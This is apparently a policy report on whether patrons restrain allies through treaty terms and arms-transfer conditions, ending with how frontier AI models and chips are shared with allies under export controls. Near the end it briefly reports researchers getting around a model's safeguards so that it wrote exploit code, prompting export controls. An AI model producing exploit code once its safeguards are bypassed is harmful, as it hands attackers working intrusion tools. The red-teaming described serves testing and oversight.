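An emboldened client can get more than its patron would like without fighting. In *The Unforeseen Consequences of Extended Deterrence*, Narang and Mehta (2019) studied crises from 1950 to 2000 involving states under a "nuclear umbrella", a nuclear power's promise to defend a state without nuclear weapons. They found no evidence that these promises made war, or lower-level violence involving both sides, more likely. Instead, potential targets seemed to offer the protected states more concessions to avoid a fight. Narang and Mehta conclude that moral hazard under the umbrella is real but affects who gets what, without much changing the risk of war.

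This is only partly reassuring. A count of wars would miss any case in which a client won demands that its patron opposed. The peace also depends on rivals continuing to give way. Mehta has since taken a darker view of this and other evidence. According to the description of her later book project in *The Patron's Dilemma* (2023), the mechanisms that make a nuclear umbrella work also raise the risk of moral hazard, and a patron can reduce this risk only by making its commitment less certain.

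Alliances can also help a patron persuade its client to compromise. *To Concede or to Resist?* (Fang, Johnson and Leeds, 2014) models a crisis in which a target's ally affects both what the challenger demands and how the target responds. A target that values the alliance highly has reason to concede when its ally urges it to, since by refusing it could lose the ally's support in the war and perhaps the alliance itself. The paper concludes that allies often steer crises towards peace. In this account the patron has leverage because it is hard to replace, so its leverage shrinks as the client finds other suppliers.

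### How often do allies drag their patrons into war?

If moral hazard were a serious problem, one might expect patrons to have fought many wars against their will. Michael Beckley's *The Myth of Entangling Alliances* (2015) examines the 188 militarized disputes that involved the United States between 1948 and 2010 and finds only five in which an alliance even arguably drew the country in: the Taiwan Strait crises of 1954 and 1995–96, the Vietnam War, and the interventions in Bosnia and Kosovo. Beckley doubted even those, because American leaders had other reasons to act in each case.

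Beckley's explanation is that the United States has managed its alliances well. It writes loopholes into its treaties, sidesteps commitments that become too burdensome, and has so many allies that some usually press for caution when another wants action. It also makes some promises explicit, which deters enemies and lets allies know where its support ends.

Tongfi Kim's *Why Alliances Entangle But Seldom Entrap States* (2011) gives a more general reason. Kim uses "entrapment" only for cases where an ally drags a state into a conflict through risky or aggressive behaviour that their agreement does not cover. A state damages its reputation by breaking a promise, but it has not promised to support such behaviour, so it can stay out with little harm to itself. A sensible ally knows this and does not count on being rescued. Scholars who think entrapment is common have to assume, as Zagare and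 Kilgour do in their model, that a patron may fear losing its ally more than it fears the war.

This is a strong case against the claim that American alliances regularly cause unwanted wars. But rare events can still do great harm, and one of Beckley's five is Vietnam. A count of the patron's wars also leaves out those that clients fought without it, in defiance of its wishes. In 1956, Britain and France, both NATO members, attacked Egypt with Israel without telling Washington. The United States did not join them and used financial pressure to make them withdraw, so the Suez crisis is not among Beckley's five, even though the United States had plainly failed to restrain its allies at the start.

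### Patrons choose whom they back

Critics of the reassuring studies also question the evidence, because patrons do not make promises at random. If patrons give firm promises to safe allies and vague ones to dangerous allies, firm promises will look safer in the historical record than they are.

An example with invented numbers shows how misleading this can be. Suppose a firm promise doubles a state's yearly chance of starting a dispute, from 1% to 2% for contented states and from 10% to 20% for ambitious ones. Patrons can tell the two apart and back only the contented ones. A researcher will then find that 2% of states with a promise start disputes each year, compared with 10% of states without one, and may conclude that promises make states peaceful. The researcher can correct for this only by measuring ambition, which Benson, Bentley and Ray tried to do with public statements.

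There are good reasons to think patrons choose this way. Benson's theory predicts that a patron is more likely to make an ambiguous promise when it wants different things from its client, when it is much stronger than the client, and when it cannot easily see who started a fight. Chiba, Johnson and Leeds, in *Careful Commitments*, examined treaties from 1815 to 2003 and found that alliances among democracies are more likely to promise consultation and less likely to commit leaders in advance to fighting. They argue that democratic leaders face serious consequences for breaking their word, so they promise carefully. Beckley's loopholes fit the same pattern. He treats them as the reason American alliances are safe, but they also mean that the cases he studied include few unconditional promises to reckless clients.

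The bias could also run the other way. Patrons may promise unconditional help when they can see a war coming, which would make the promise look more dangerous than it is. The counts in *Ally provocateur* show little sign that patrons screened out revisionist clients. About 1.5% of cases with an unconditional promise involve a revisionist state, compared with 1.7% of cases without one. The measure of revisionism is crude, so this does not refute the critics, but it suggests that patrons were either worse at picking safe clients than the critics assume or less concerned about it.

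### The Taiwan treaty and the Quemoy crises

The best-known loophole in an American alliance is in the 1954 treaty with Taiwan. China began shelling Quemoy in September of that year, when Chiang Kai-shek still meant to retake the mainland. The treaty left the defense of offshore islands such as Quemoy to later agreement, and promised only that each party would "act to meet the common danger in accordance with its constitutional processes". Congress could therefore block American intervention even if China attacked Taiwan itself.

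According to Benson, Washington added a further restraint by insisting on an exchange of notes, kept secret from Beijing, stating that the United States would decide at its own discretion whether to help the Nationalists. The notes also required joint agreement for any use of force from Nationalist territory, except in an emergency that was clearly self-defence. Meanwhile, Eisenhower and Dulles spoke freely about using nuclear weapons against China. They wanted Mao Zedong to believe that the United States would fight and Chiang to doubt it, a strategy Dulles called "deterrence by uncertainty".

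Thomas Schelling, an economist whose work shaped deterrence theory, thought the ambiguity was a mistake because an enemy that sees a loophole will take the threat less seriously. Benson replies that Schelling did not consider the client. But Benson also doubts that a patron can keep telling its client and its enemy different things, since each can work out what the patron needs the other to believe.

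Chiang got around the treaty's wording by putting so many troops on the offshore islands that losing them would matter to the United States. In early 1955 he agreed to give up the Tachen Islands, farther north, and the US Navy helped to evacuate them. In April Eisenhower sent two senior officials to Taipei to suggest that he leave Quemoy and Matsu too. Chiang refused, and by 1958 he had stationed about a third of his ground forces on the offshore islands. The treaty still did not cover Quemoy, but losing the garrison would have crippled the army that defended Taiwan, which the treaty did cover.

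China resumed heavy shelling in August 1958. American warships escorted the Nationalists' supply convoys but stopped three miles from the islands, and the United States gave Chiang's air force Sidewinder missiles, which his pilots used against Chinese fighters that September. The garrison held. In October, after the worst had passed, Dulles went to Taipei and obtained a joint statement in which Chiang's government said it would rely mainly on political principles, not force, to free the mainland.

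Chiang never launched his invasion, but it is hard to say how much of that was due to the treaty and the request for restraint in its secret notes. He knew his army could not cross the strait and survive on the other side without American ships, aircraft and supplies, so he might have held back anyway.

### From promises to software

The whole literature has this problem. The main datasets record what a patron promised to do in a war, but not the weapons and intelligence it had already supplied. If weakness helped restrain clients in the past, as it probably did with Chiang, AI that makes a client stronger could remove a restraint that the studies never measured.

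The finding about conditions applies best to AI sharing. Giving a client model weights resembles the unconditional promises in Benson's data, though it is milder in one respect, because software alone does not commit anyone to fight beside the client. Hosted access is closer to a conditional pact if the patron promises to continue it only in wars the client did not start.

Narang and Mehta's result may apply less well to AI sharing, because a nuclear umbrella is usually public, while rivals may not know how much AI help a client has received.

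Researchers repeating these studies for frontier AI would also need to count something other than militarized disputes. Lists of those disputes may omit cyber intrusions and covert killings, because the victim may not know who was responsible or may prefer to keep quiet. A client could use shared AI for many such operations against its patron's wishes and still appear peaceful in the data.

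## Have conditions on arms deliveries restrained the recipients?

American conditions on arms have seldom stopped a client from fighting a war it had already begun, though they have sometimes limited which weapons it used. The evidence is about weapons rather than AI, but it covers deliveries, which the alliance studies leave out. A patron that supplies weapons should have leverage because it can withhold them. Conditionality is an attempt to use that leverage by making supply depend on how the recipient behaves.

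### What American law requires

Under the Arms Export Control Act, the main statute, a government that buys American weapons must agree to use them only for certain purposes, chiefly internal security, legitimate self-defence and collective operations consistent with the UN Charter. It must also agree not to pass them to anyone else without the President's consent. Before a sale, officials must also consider whether it might "increase the possibility of outbreak or escalation of conflict", according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Arms Sales and Human Rights* (2025). After the sale, the legal issue is only whether the client used the weapons for a permitted purpose.

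The act does not define "legitimate self-defence". The Congressional Research Service's 2012 report *U.S. Defense Articles and Services Supplied to Foreign Recipients* explains that the President or Congress has to decide what the term means in each dispute, and presidents have often interpreted it broadly. When Israeli aircraft bombed the headquarters of the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) in Tunis in 1985, the Reagan administration called the raid "understandable as an expression of self-defense".

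Under US law, the President must tell Congress on learning that a recipient may have seriously violated the terms of its arms deliveries. If the President or Congress then formally finds a violation, sales, credits and deliveries to that recipient stop. Neither made such a finding between 1976, when Congress rewrote the law, and 2012. Presidents have preferred another provision, which lets them suspend any contract when the national interest requires it, without accusing the recipient of a violation.

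The Leahy laws bar American assistance to a foreign military or police unit if there is credible information that the unit has committed torture, extrajudicial killing, enforced disappearance or rape. They do little to prevent escalation, because a unit can start a war without committing any of those crimes. They also cover only support that American taxpayers fund, so they do not apply to weapons a client buys with its own money.

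Presidents also set their own conditions, which their successors can cancel. Joe Biden's National Security Memorandum 20, of February 2024, required recipients to promise in writing that they would use American arms in line with international law. Israel gave its assurances on March 20, 2024, JNS (2025) reported. In May the administration told Congress that Israel may have breached international humanitarian law, according to The Jerusalem Post, but the administration accepted the assurances and kept supplying weapons. Donald Trump's administration rescinded the memorandum in February 2025.

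The statutes remain in force, but the policy for applying them is now looser. Biden's arms transfer policy barred a sale if officials thought it "more likely than not" that the buyer would use the weapons for genocide, crimes against humanity or other serious violations, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinstitutes 2018 Arms Trade Policy* (2025). In March 2025 Trump revoked that policy and returned to his own from 2018, which bars a sale only if officials know when they approve it that the buyer will commit such crimes, something they rarely know about a future war.

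In February 2026 Trump ordered officials to find "efficiencies" in monitoring sensitive weapons, approving transfers to third countries and notifying Congress. The Stimson Center's *The America First Arms Transfer Strategy Reorders US Arms Transfer Priorities* describes most of these instructions as a reduction in regulation. The order also treats arms sales partly as a way to pay for American factories. *Implications of Trump's Arms Sales Strategy* (Fang, 2026) describes a plan to use the revenue to strengthen the defence industry. A government that needs this revenue will find it harder to suspend a sale.

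### Counting weapons and watching what they do

Conditions work only if the supplier finds out when a recipient breaks them. The Pentagon's Golden Sentry programme monitors weapons sold between governments, and the State Department's Blue Lantern programme monitors companies' direct sales. Embassy staff have to check at least one American-supplied item each quarter, and often do it while visiting a base for another reason. For sensitive items, such as night-vision devices and certain missiles, they count the stock by serial number every year and inspect the storage.

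These inspections can show that a missile is missing, but not what the client hit with the missiles it fired. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, concluded in 2022 that the Pentagon had not designed its monitoring to detect whether clients used weapons for unauthorized purposes. GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025) reports that the Pentagon had listed 158 possible violations by February 2025. Of the 53 cases still open, 23 had been with the State Department for more than three years. In one closed case, an adversary had obtained an American anti-tank missile, and the official responsible said he had not investigated, even though the list gave the missile's serial number.

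The auditors picked 12 incidents in 12 countries for closer study. While the investigations were open, American officials approved at least $46 billion in new arms sales to those countries. The department did act in some cases. After one unauthorized transfer, it paused security assistance to the country and moved millions of dollars elsewhere. But it reported only three violations to Congress from 2019 on.

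In May 2026 the Pentagon set new criteria for deciding which weapons need the stricter checks. A memo from the DSCA (2026), the Pentagon agency that manages arms sales, lists sensitive technical information, built-in encryption and a high risk of diversion. Because these criteria are meant to keep technology from reaching unauthorized users, they would suit an AI system if the patron feared that the client might leak it, but they would not help the patron learn which targets the client chose with it.

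### What happens when patrons try to use arms as influence

The largest collection of cases is in Sislin (1994), *Arms as Influence*, which examines 191 American attempts between 1950 and 1992 to use arms transfers to change a recipient's behavior. Sislin tested sixteen factors that might explain which attempts succeeded. Promises and rewards were more likely to work. The United States also did better when it wanted to change a client's foreign policy, when the client had a civilian government, and when it supplied a larger share of the client's arms. It succeeded more often in the first half of the Cold War, when it was generally more powerful.

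Success in influencing a client's foreign policy doesn't necessarily show that a patron can restrain its use of force, because foreign policy also includes much smaller favours, such as a vote at the United Nations. An ally that will trade a vote for a squadron of jets may still refuse to call off an offensive. The finding about supply shares is more useful here, because it suggests that a patron's leverage grows with the client's dependence.

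Large amounts of military aid do not seem to make recipients more cooperative in general. *US Military Aid and Recipient State Cooperation* (Sullivan, Tessman and Li, 2011) used records of individual events between 1990 and 2004 to score how cooperatively governments behaved towards the United States. With limited exceptions, more military aid led to less cooperation. The statistical models allowed for the possibility that Washington gives aid to governments that already disagree with it, and for how similar the two countries' preferences were.

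The same study found that the United States did not use aid as a reward or a punishment. Clients that cooperated more tended to get less aid later, while less cooperative clients often got more. Sullivan calls this reverse leverage in *Is Military Aid an Effective Tool for U.S. Foreign Policy?* The amount of aid reflects how much the United States needs the client for bases, oil or intelligence, and the client may find another source of weapons more easily than the United States can find another partner in the same place. Cooperation in general is not the same as restraint in war, so the study does not show that arming a client makes it more reckless, but it does suggest that the threat to stop aid was often empty.

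Patrons also tend to send weapons to the clients they trust least. In 2015, American treaty allies received 2% of the money that Washington gave foreign governments to buy weapons, while Israel, Egypt, Jordan, Pakistan and Iraq, none of them treaty allies, received over 90%. *To Arm or to Ally?* (Yarhi-Milo, Lanoszka and Cooper, 2016) explains this by whether the client shares the patron's main enemy and whether it can hold off its own. A patron gives a treaty to a client that shares its main enemy, and also sends large amounts of arms if the client is weak. If the two share only some interests and the client is weak, the patron sends arms without a firm treaty, because it wants the client to survive but does not want to fight its wars. If such a client is strong, the patron should give it neither.

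American records on Israel fit this fairly well. In 1963 Israeli prime minister David Ben-Gurion asked President Kennedy for a treaty or for arms equal to those of the Arab states. Kennedy refused the treaty, partly because he thought Israel could already defend itself and partly because he wanted good relations with Egypt. He had already agreed to sell Israel Hawk anti-aircraft missiles, which were defensive. When Israel asked for a further 100 Skyhawk and 25 Phantom jets in 1969, a White House working group warned that granting the full request would "blow the place apart". Other officials worried that a refusal would encourage a "go-it-alone psychology" in Israel and reduce Washington's influence.

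The theory predicts which arms a patron will offer but not whether the client will obey the patron's conditions. Yarhi-Milo and colleagues say that clients can break agreements about the use of weapons in a crisis and that violations are hard to verify. They still think arms carry less risk of entrapment than a treaty, since a patron that has only sent weapons has not promised to fight. If they are right, patrons will be tempted to send AI to the same clients, those they would not trust with a firm treaty. Patrons would then have to rely on conditions to limit the risk of entrapment, as they rely on treaty wording with other allies.

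Clients can also exploit a patron's concern for its reputation to get more weapons. *Arms for influence?* (Spindel 2023) calls this "loyalty coercion". A client with a record of loyalty complains that its patron is abandoning it, and the patron sends more weapons so that its other allies will not lose confidence. Taiwan did this in the 1970s, while Washington was trying to befriend China. Henry Kissinger said privately that the United States did not need Taiwan, but he worried about how a sudden reversal would look to other countries. American arms sales to Taiwan rose from $139.4 million in 1977 to $209 million in 1980, even as Washington cut formal ties. Pakistan made the same complaint with little success because it had been courting China, and the United States embargoed it after its 1965 war with India.

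Spindel's evidence is about how many weapons clients can extract, and Taiwan did not use the extra jets to attack anyone. Still, a patron that is unwilling to cut supplies for the sake of its own diplomacy will probably struggle to cut them while its client is at war.

*The Risks and Rewards of Arms and Influence* (2026), a University of Chicago dissertation, examines how Iraq (1958–1982) and Pakistan (1947–1981) responded to repeated cuts in their arms supplies. It argues that a client's response depends on whether it can get the weapons elsewhere and whether it believes the patron really cares about its security. The client may give in, bargain, endure the shortage or find another supplier. On this view, a threat made in anger can fail even against a client with no other supplier, because the client may decide that its patron is not really committed to its security and stop heeding its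 demands.

### Five attempts at restraint

For each case, the table shows whether the United States threatened to withhold arms, whether it did so, and whether the client changed course. Israel in 1981 and 1982 has two rows because the suspensions were so different.

| Case | Threat? | Carried out? | Did the client change course? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey in Cyprus, 1974–78 | Yes, after the invasion | Yes, for over three years, with partial relief after eight months | No |
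| Israel, Iraqi reactor, 1981 | No public threat beforehand | Yes, for about ten weeks | No |
| Israel, cluster bombs in Lebanon, 1982 | No public threat beforehand | Yes, until 1988, for one type of weapon | No sign that the ban changed the war |
| Saudi Arabia in Yemen, 2015–22 | Yes, several times | In part, and the next President reversed it | Late, and for several reasons |
| Israel in Rafah, 2024 | Yes | One shipment | In part |
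| Ukraine, long-range missiles, 2022–24 | Yes, as a term of delivery | No need | It kept to the limits on those missiles |

The US embargo on Turkey is the strongest test of a real cut-off. Turkey used American equipment to invade Cyprus in July 1974, after a coup backed by Greece's military government. The president and Congress disagreed over whether the invasion broke the 1947 agreement governing the weapons. The administration paused new credits and large sales but let Turkey buy spare parts. Congress voted for an embargo in October but let President Gerald Ford delay it until February 5, 1975, except for three weeks in December. By that February, Turkey had held more than a third of the island for almost six months.

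Eight days after the American arms embargo on Turkey took effect, the Turkish Cypriots proclaimed their own state. In July 1975, when the House of Representatives refused to lift the embargo, Turkey halted American operations at most bases on its soil, including posts that monitored Soviet missile tests. Congress eased the embargo in October, and President Jimmy Carter ended it in September 1978, but Turkish troops are still in Cyprus.

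On June 7, 1981, Israeli pilots flying American-made jets destroyed a nuclear reactor near Baghdad. The Reagan administration told Congress that Israel "may" have violated its 1952 agreement with the United States, and held back four F-16 fighters and later another twelve aircraft. In July, while the first four were still on hold, the Israeli air force bombed PLO offices in a crowded part of Beirut. Israel accepted an American-brokered ceasefire with the PLO a week later, and the administration released all the aircraft on August 17. But Israel never gave up the right to repeat the reactor raid, and in 2007 it destroyed a reactor in Syria.

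The 1982 suspension was narrower. After reports that Israel had dropped American cluster bombs on civilian areas during its invasion of Lebanon, Reagan stopped exporting them, and the ban lasted until November 1988. It did not affect the aircraft, tanks or shells the invasion depended on, so it could not have forced Israel to leave. A ban on one weapon can express disapproval or spare some civilians, but it gives the patron little control over a campaign.

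Saudi Arabia began bombing Yemen in March 2015 with American weapons, and American tanker aircraft refuelled its jets. After an air strike killed about 140 people at a funeral in October 2016, Barack Obama's administration blocked a sale of kits that turn ordinary bombs into guided ones. Donald Trump approved the sale the next year. In November 2018, a month after Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, the United States stopped refuelling the jets. In December the Saudi-led coalition accepted a ceasefire around the port of Hodeidah, on the same day that the Senate voted to end American support for the war. American pressure appears to have influenced the coalition, though UN mediators and fear of famine also pushed it to stop.

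The ceasefire covered only one port, and the war continued. Congress voted in 2019 to block $8 billion of arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but Trump vetoed the measure. Biden ended American support for "offensive operations" in February 2021, but the coalition was still bombing in January 2022, when a strike on a prison killed more than 80 people. A truce began that April. In the meantime, according to Spindel, the Saudis discussed buying Russian air-defence missiles and accused the Biden administration of mistreating them.

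In March 2024 Biden called an Israeli assault on Rafah, the city in southern Gaza where over a million displaced people were sheltering, a "red line". In the same interview he said he would not cut off all weapons. In early May his administration held back 3,500 bombs, about half of them 2,000-pounders, and he warned publicly that he would stop supplying the weapons Israel would use in a full assault on the city. Israeli troops had already seized the border crossing at Rafah, and by the end of the month they reached the city centre.

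American officials argued that Israel had changed its plan by moving most of the civilians out first and attacking in stages. They may be right, but it is hard to tell whether the Israeli army would have done the same anyway. Other weapons kept arriving throughout, and the administration released the 500-pound bombs in July. Miller (2026), in *Does the Security Assistance the US Provides Really Work?*, calls Biden's general approach a "bear hug". The administration claimed that its close support gave it the access it needed to moderate Israel's conduct, but Miller judges that the approach failed.

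### Why withholding arms often fails

In the Turkish and Israeli cases, the suspension began after the client had used the weapons. Officials who feel they must wait for a violation before acting give up their warning time. Israel's raid on the reactor took eight F-16s and an afternoon, and withholding four more aircraft could not undo it. In longer wars, a cut-off hurts only when the client begins to run out of supplies, and by then it may have taken what it wanted. When Indonesia invaded East Timor in December 1975, the Ford administration stopped taking new orders but kept delivering equipment that was already on its way. Sales resumed within eight months.

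Withholding arms also does less damage when the recipient can buy them elsewhere. Miller argues that American officials are so afraid of clients buying Chinese, Russian or Iranian arms that junior partners can credibly threaten to do so, and that clients had fewer alternatives during the Cold War. The Center for International Policy's *Arms Without Leverage* makes a similar point about South Asia, where India buys from several countries and Pakistan has turned to China. Clients can also make their own equipment. In 1975, the year the US embargo took effect, Turkey founded Aselsan, now one of its largest defence companies, to make military radios.

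But this cannot be the whole explanation, because Israel has defied Washington more than once even though, as Yarhi-Milo and colleagues note, it had no credible alternative to American patronage. Clients often care more than their patrons about the matter in dispute. The United States saw Cyprus as a quarrel between two useful allies, while in Turkey the safety of the Turkish Cypriots was a national cause that no prime minister could abandon in return for spare parts. Open pressure can also make it harder for leaders to give way, because they don't want to look like Washington's puppets.

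Divisions in American politics also mean that a client can reasonably expect somebody in Washington to restore its supplies. Congress forced the embargo on Turkey, and the White House spent three years trying to end it. Congress later wanted to stop arms sales over the war in Yemen, but the President refused. In May 2024 the House passed a bill to make Biden deliver the bombs he was withholding from Israel. Saudi Arabia waited about six months for the guidance kits withheld from it.

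A patron could overcome some of these problems by acting earlier and asking for less, and there is some evidence that this works.

### Where conditions have worked

In June 1964, Turkey called off a planned landing in Cyprus after President Lyndon Johnson wrote to its prime minister, İsmet İnönü, that Turkey could not use American-supplied weapons to intervene. Johnson added that NATO might not defend Turkey if the Soviet Union responded. The threat carried weight because Turkey was short of landing craft and had no other protector against the Soviet Union, and because the letter arrived before any troops had landed. Turkish pilots still bombed Greek Cypriot positions in American-made jets that August. Turkey built landing craft over the following years, and in 1974 it was able to invade without seeking American approval.

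In 1968 Johnson also got Israel, in exchange for the Phantoms, to reaffirm that it would not be the first to introduce nuclear weapons to the Middle East and to agree not to use American aircraft to carry them. This fits Sislin's finding that rewards work better, although the promise was vague enough for Israel to keep while continuing its nuclear programme.

A threat to the whole relationship can work faster than a ban on one weapon. On August 12, 1982, the heaviest day of Israeli bombing in Beirut, Reagan telephoned Prime Minister Menachem Begin. Reagan wrote in his diary that he told Begin to stop or endanger their countries' entire future relationship, and that Begin called back twenty minutes later to say he had ordered an end to the bombing. Begin gave up little by stopping, because the Israeli cabinet was already angry with its defence minister, Ariel Sharon, over the bombing, and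 the PLO had agreed in principle to leave the city. In April 2024, after Israeli strikes killed seven aid workers, Biden told Benjamin Netanyahu that American policy would depend on what Israel did for civilians. Within hours Israel agreed to open another crossing into Gaza and let aid through the port of Ashdod, which were also small concessions.

Ukraine's leaders had much more to lose, and they still kept to their patron's terms. When the United States sent HIMARS rocket launchers in June 2022, Ukraine promised not to fire their rockets into Russia, because the Biden administration feared a direct war between Russia and NATO. American officials told reporters that December that they had also secretly altered the launchers to prevent them from firing ATACMS, a missile with a much longer range. Ukraine received its first ATACMS in autumn 2023, for use only within its own borders. In May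 2024 Biden allowed Ukraine to hit forces just inside Russia with shorter-range rockets, and in November he allowed it to use ATACMS there too. There is no good public evidence that Ukraine fired ATACMS into Russia before then.

Ukraine had a strong reason to obey the limits. It depended on the United States for each new batch of missiles, received few of them, and could not buy many equivalents elsewhere. It also relied on American intelligence to find targets. The limits concerned one class of weapon and left Ukraine free to fight for its survival, so breaking them would have risked much more than it gained.

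It is less clear that the restraint was worthwhile. Critics said Russia used the delay to move aircraft out of range. Two days after the first ATACMS strike inside Russia, Moscow fired a new intermediate-range ballistic missile at Dnipro in Ukraine, but it did not attack NATO. That might mean the danger was always small, or that it had shrunk by late 2024 because Russia had grown used to Western weapons arriving in stages.

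The case also shows that a condition on equipment may do little to restrain the client itself. While Ukraine respected the limits on American missiles, it struck Russian oil refineries and air bases with its own long-range drones, sometimes against American advice.

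## Which allies get frontier AI, and on what terms?

A government that buys American missiles must promise to use them only for certain purposes, such as legitimate self-defence. The published terms on which allies get American AI mostly concern who may have the technology, how well the recipient guards it and whether it reaches anyone else, and they include no such promise. The closest thing to a limit on force is Anthropic and OpenAI's condition that allied agencies use their strongest cyber models only for defensive or authorised security work.

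The table lists the main arrangements. The last two involve the most capable models. The others mostly supply the hardware to run such models, or are examples of allies sharing less advanced military software.

| What is shared | With whom | Who decides | Published conditions | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia | US Commerce Department | Security and reporting requirements | Commerce, for chips not yet delivered |
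| Packages of chips, models and services | Countries that American companies propose | Commerce, with other departments | Export controls and rules on end users | The companies, or Commerce through export controls |
| Military AI technology under AUKUS | Australia and Britain | The three governments | Authorised users only, no unapproved transfer to outsiders | Each government, for its own technology |
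| Palantir's Maven Smart System | NATO's operational command | NATO and Palantir | Contract not public | Probably Palantir, or Washington through export controls |
| Weights of Meta's Llama models | Several allied governments, NATO and EU institutions | Meta | Meta's licence | Nobody, for copies already downloaded |
| Anthropic's Mythos models | Selected organisations in more than 15 countries, including the EU's cybersecurity agency | Anthropic, after talks with Washington | Security requirements, defensive use only | Anthropic or Commerce |
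| OpenAI's cyber models | NATO institutions, agencies in France, Germany and Poland, and a Ukrainian ministry | OpenAI | Vetted users, authorised security work | OpenAI or Commerce |

### Chips and the rules for exporting them

In its last full week, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule on "AI diffusion" that sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could buy advanced AI chips almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could get practically none. The remaining countries, about 120, faced a cap on how many they could buy. This group included Poland and Portugal, which are NATO members, and Israel, a very close partner.

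The rule also required a licence to export the weights of the most capable closed models, those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. It was the first general American control on model weights. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of it, Donald Trump's Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. The department said the rule would have burdened American companies and offended dozens of countries by putting them in a second tier. That left the older chip controls in place, under which most treaty allies could buy chips without a licence but the Gulf states needed one.

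Trump then made exports a goal, ordering the Commerce Department in July 2025 to set up the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose packages that combine chips, data centres, models, security and applications, and they name the countries they want to sell to. Officials choose which packages get federal help, such as loans and diplomatic support. The companies must obey export controls and rules on end users. The program aims partly to make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries, so the government will be reluctant to cut off a customer who might turn to China.

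The Gulf has seen the biggest deals. During Trump's visit in May 2025, the United States and the UAE announced a campus of data centres in Abu Dhabi that would eventually draw five gigawatts, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. In November the Commerce Department allowed G42 of the UAE and Humain of Saudi Arabia to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips each, provided they met strict security and reporting requirements. The announced conditions were meant to keep the chips from unauthorised users. They did not address Saudi conduct in a future war, even though Washington had stopped refuelling Saudi jets during the war in Yemen.

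Commercial chips can also have military uses, because a data centre that runs a customer-service model in the morning can process drone video in the afternoon.

### AUKUS and NATO's Maven system

AUKUS, the partnership that Australia, Britain and the United States announced in 2021, is best known for its plan to give Australia nuclear-powered submarines. Its second part, known as Pillar II, covers joint work on AI, autonomous systems, cyber, hypersonic missiles and a few other technologies. In the first AI trial, in England in April 2023, the three countries ran drones and ground vehicles together to detect and track military targets. They swapped AI models and retrained them while the machines were operating. They have also developed shared algorithms to process sonar data for P-8 submarine-hunting aircraft.

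These models are small and specialised, but AUKUS matters because it is the nearest thing to a standing agreement for militaries to share AI with each other. In August 2024 the State Department exempted much of the defence trade among the three countries from licences, as long as both sender and receiver are authorised and the item is not on a list of excluded technologies. A recipient still needs approval to pass an item to an outsider. To qualify, Britain and Australia had to show that their export controls were comparable to the American ones, because Washington wanted to be sure that its technology would not leak through them.

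NATO bought its main AI system, the Maven Smart System, from the American company Palantir. Its communications agency, the NCIA, agreed to the purchase in March 2025 for Allied Command Operations, the headquarters that runs the alliance's military operations. The software combines satellite images, drone video and reports into one picture, and helps staff find targets and plan. NATO said the purchase took six months from setting out the requirement to signing the deal, one of the fastest in its history. The contract is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether it limits what NATO does with the system.

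Limits on use may matter less for a system at NATO headquarters than for one supplied to a single state. NATO needs its members' consensus to start an operation, so the shared system is unlikely to lead one ally to start a war on its own. This reasoning doesn't apply to a copy held by one country, and Palantir also supplies Britain, Israel and Ukraine directly.

Meta, which publishes the weights of its Llama models, has gone furthest in letting allies keep the models they receive. Its general licence forbids military use. In late 2024 it made an exception for the United States and its four closest intelligence partners, and in September 2025 it extended the exception to France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, and NATO and EU institutions. These governments could already download the weights, so Meta gave them only permission to use them for military purposes. If a ministry broke the licence,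 Meta could do little more than sue. By September 2025 Llama was some way behind the best models, so the loss of control mattered less.

### The June order and the allies it caught

Washington became much more interested in who had access to frontier AI once models could find and exploit software flaws better than most specialists. In April 2026 Anthropic gave one such model, Claude Mythos Preview, to about 50 organisations through Project Glasswing so that defenders could find flaws in important software before attackers did. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced about 150 further members based in more than 15 countries. Many of these new members run power, water or communications networks, and each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting the model.

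The announcement named no governments. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) had reported the day before that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would join. Unnamed sources said that NATO and the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, would get access, according to a summary in Latent Space's *Anthropic to expand Mythos access to more than 15 countries* (2026). Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Anthropic Mythos* explains that members may use Mythos only for defence.

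On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5, for the public, blocks requests that look like hacking, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Three days later the Commerce Department sent the order that led Anthropic to switch off both worldwide, because the company could not check its users' nationality.

The government issued the order after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, not because of anything an ally had done. The model identified software flaws and in one case wrote code to exploit one. Anthropic argued in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the finding was minor, because every other model it tested, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could write the same code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion. Whether or not the finding was minor, the government was worried about dangerous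 abilities reaching the wrong people, and its order treated French defenders and Chinese hackers alike.

The order also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client advisory, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the order the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The firm warned companies to look for software that called the models automatically, since users may not know they depend on a service until it fails. An allied ministry with a dozen contractors would have the same problem.

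The legal instrument seems to have been an "is informed" letter, according to Digital Applied (2026), a company blog. Such a letter lets the Commerce Department tell one company that it needs a licence for one product, without first writing a rule for everybody. It gives allies no notice of where they stand. The diffusion rule might have given them some, although it controlled weights and not the use of a hosted model.

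American organisations got Mythos 5 back first, on June 26. When the government lifted the controls on June 30, Anthropic was still discussing with officials how to widen access to its other partners at home and abroad. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) describes the letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ended the restrictions. Lutnick based the decision on Anthropic's commitments to detect and report security risks, to work with the government on how it releases current and future models, and to disclose malicious activity involving the two models. The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic fell short or circumstances changed.

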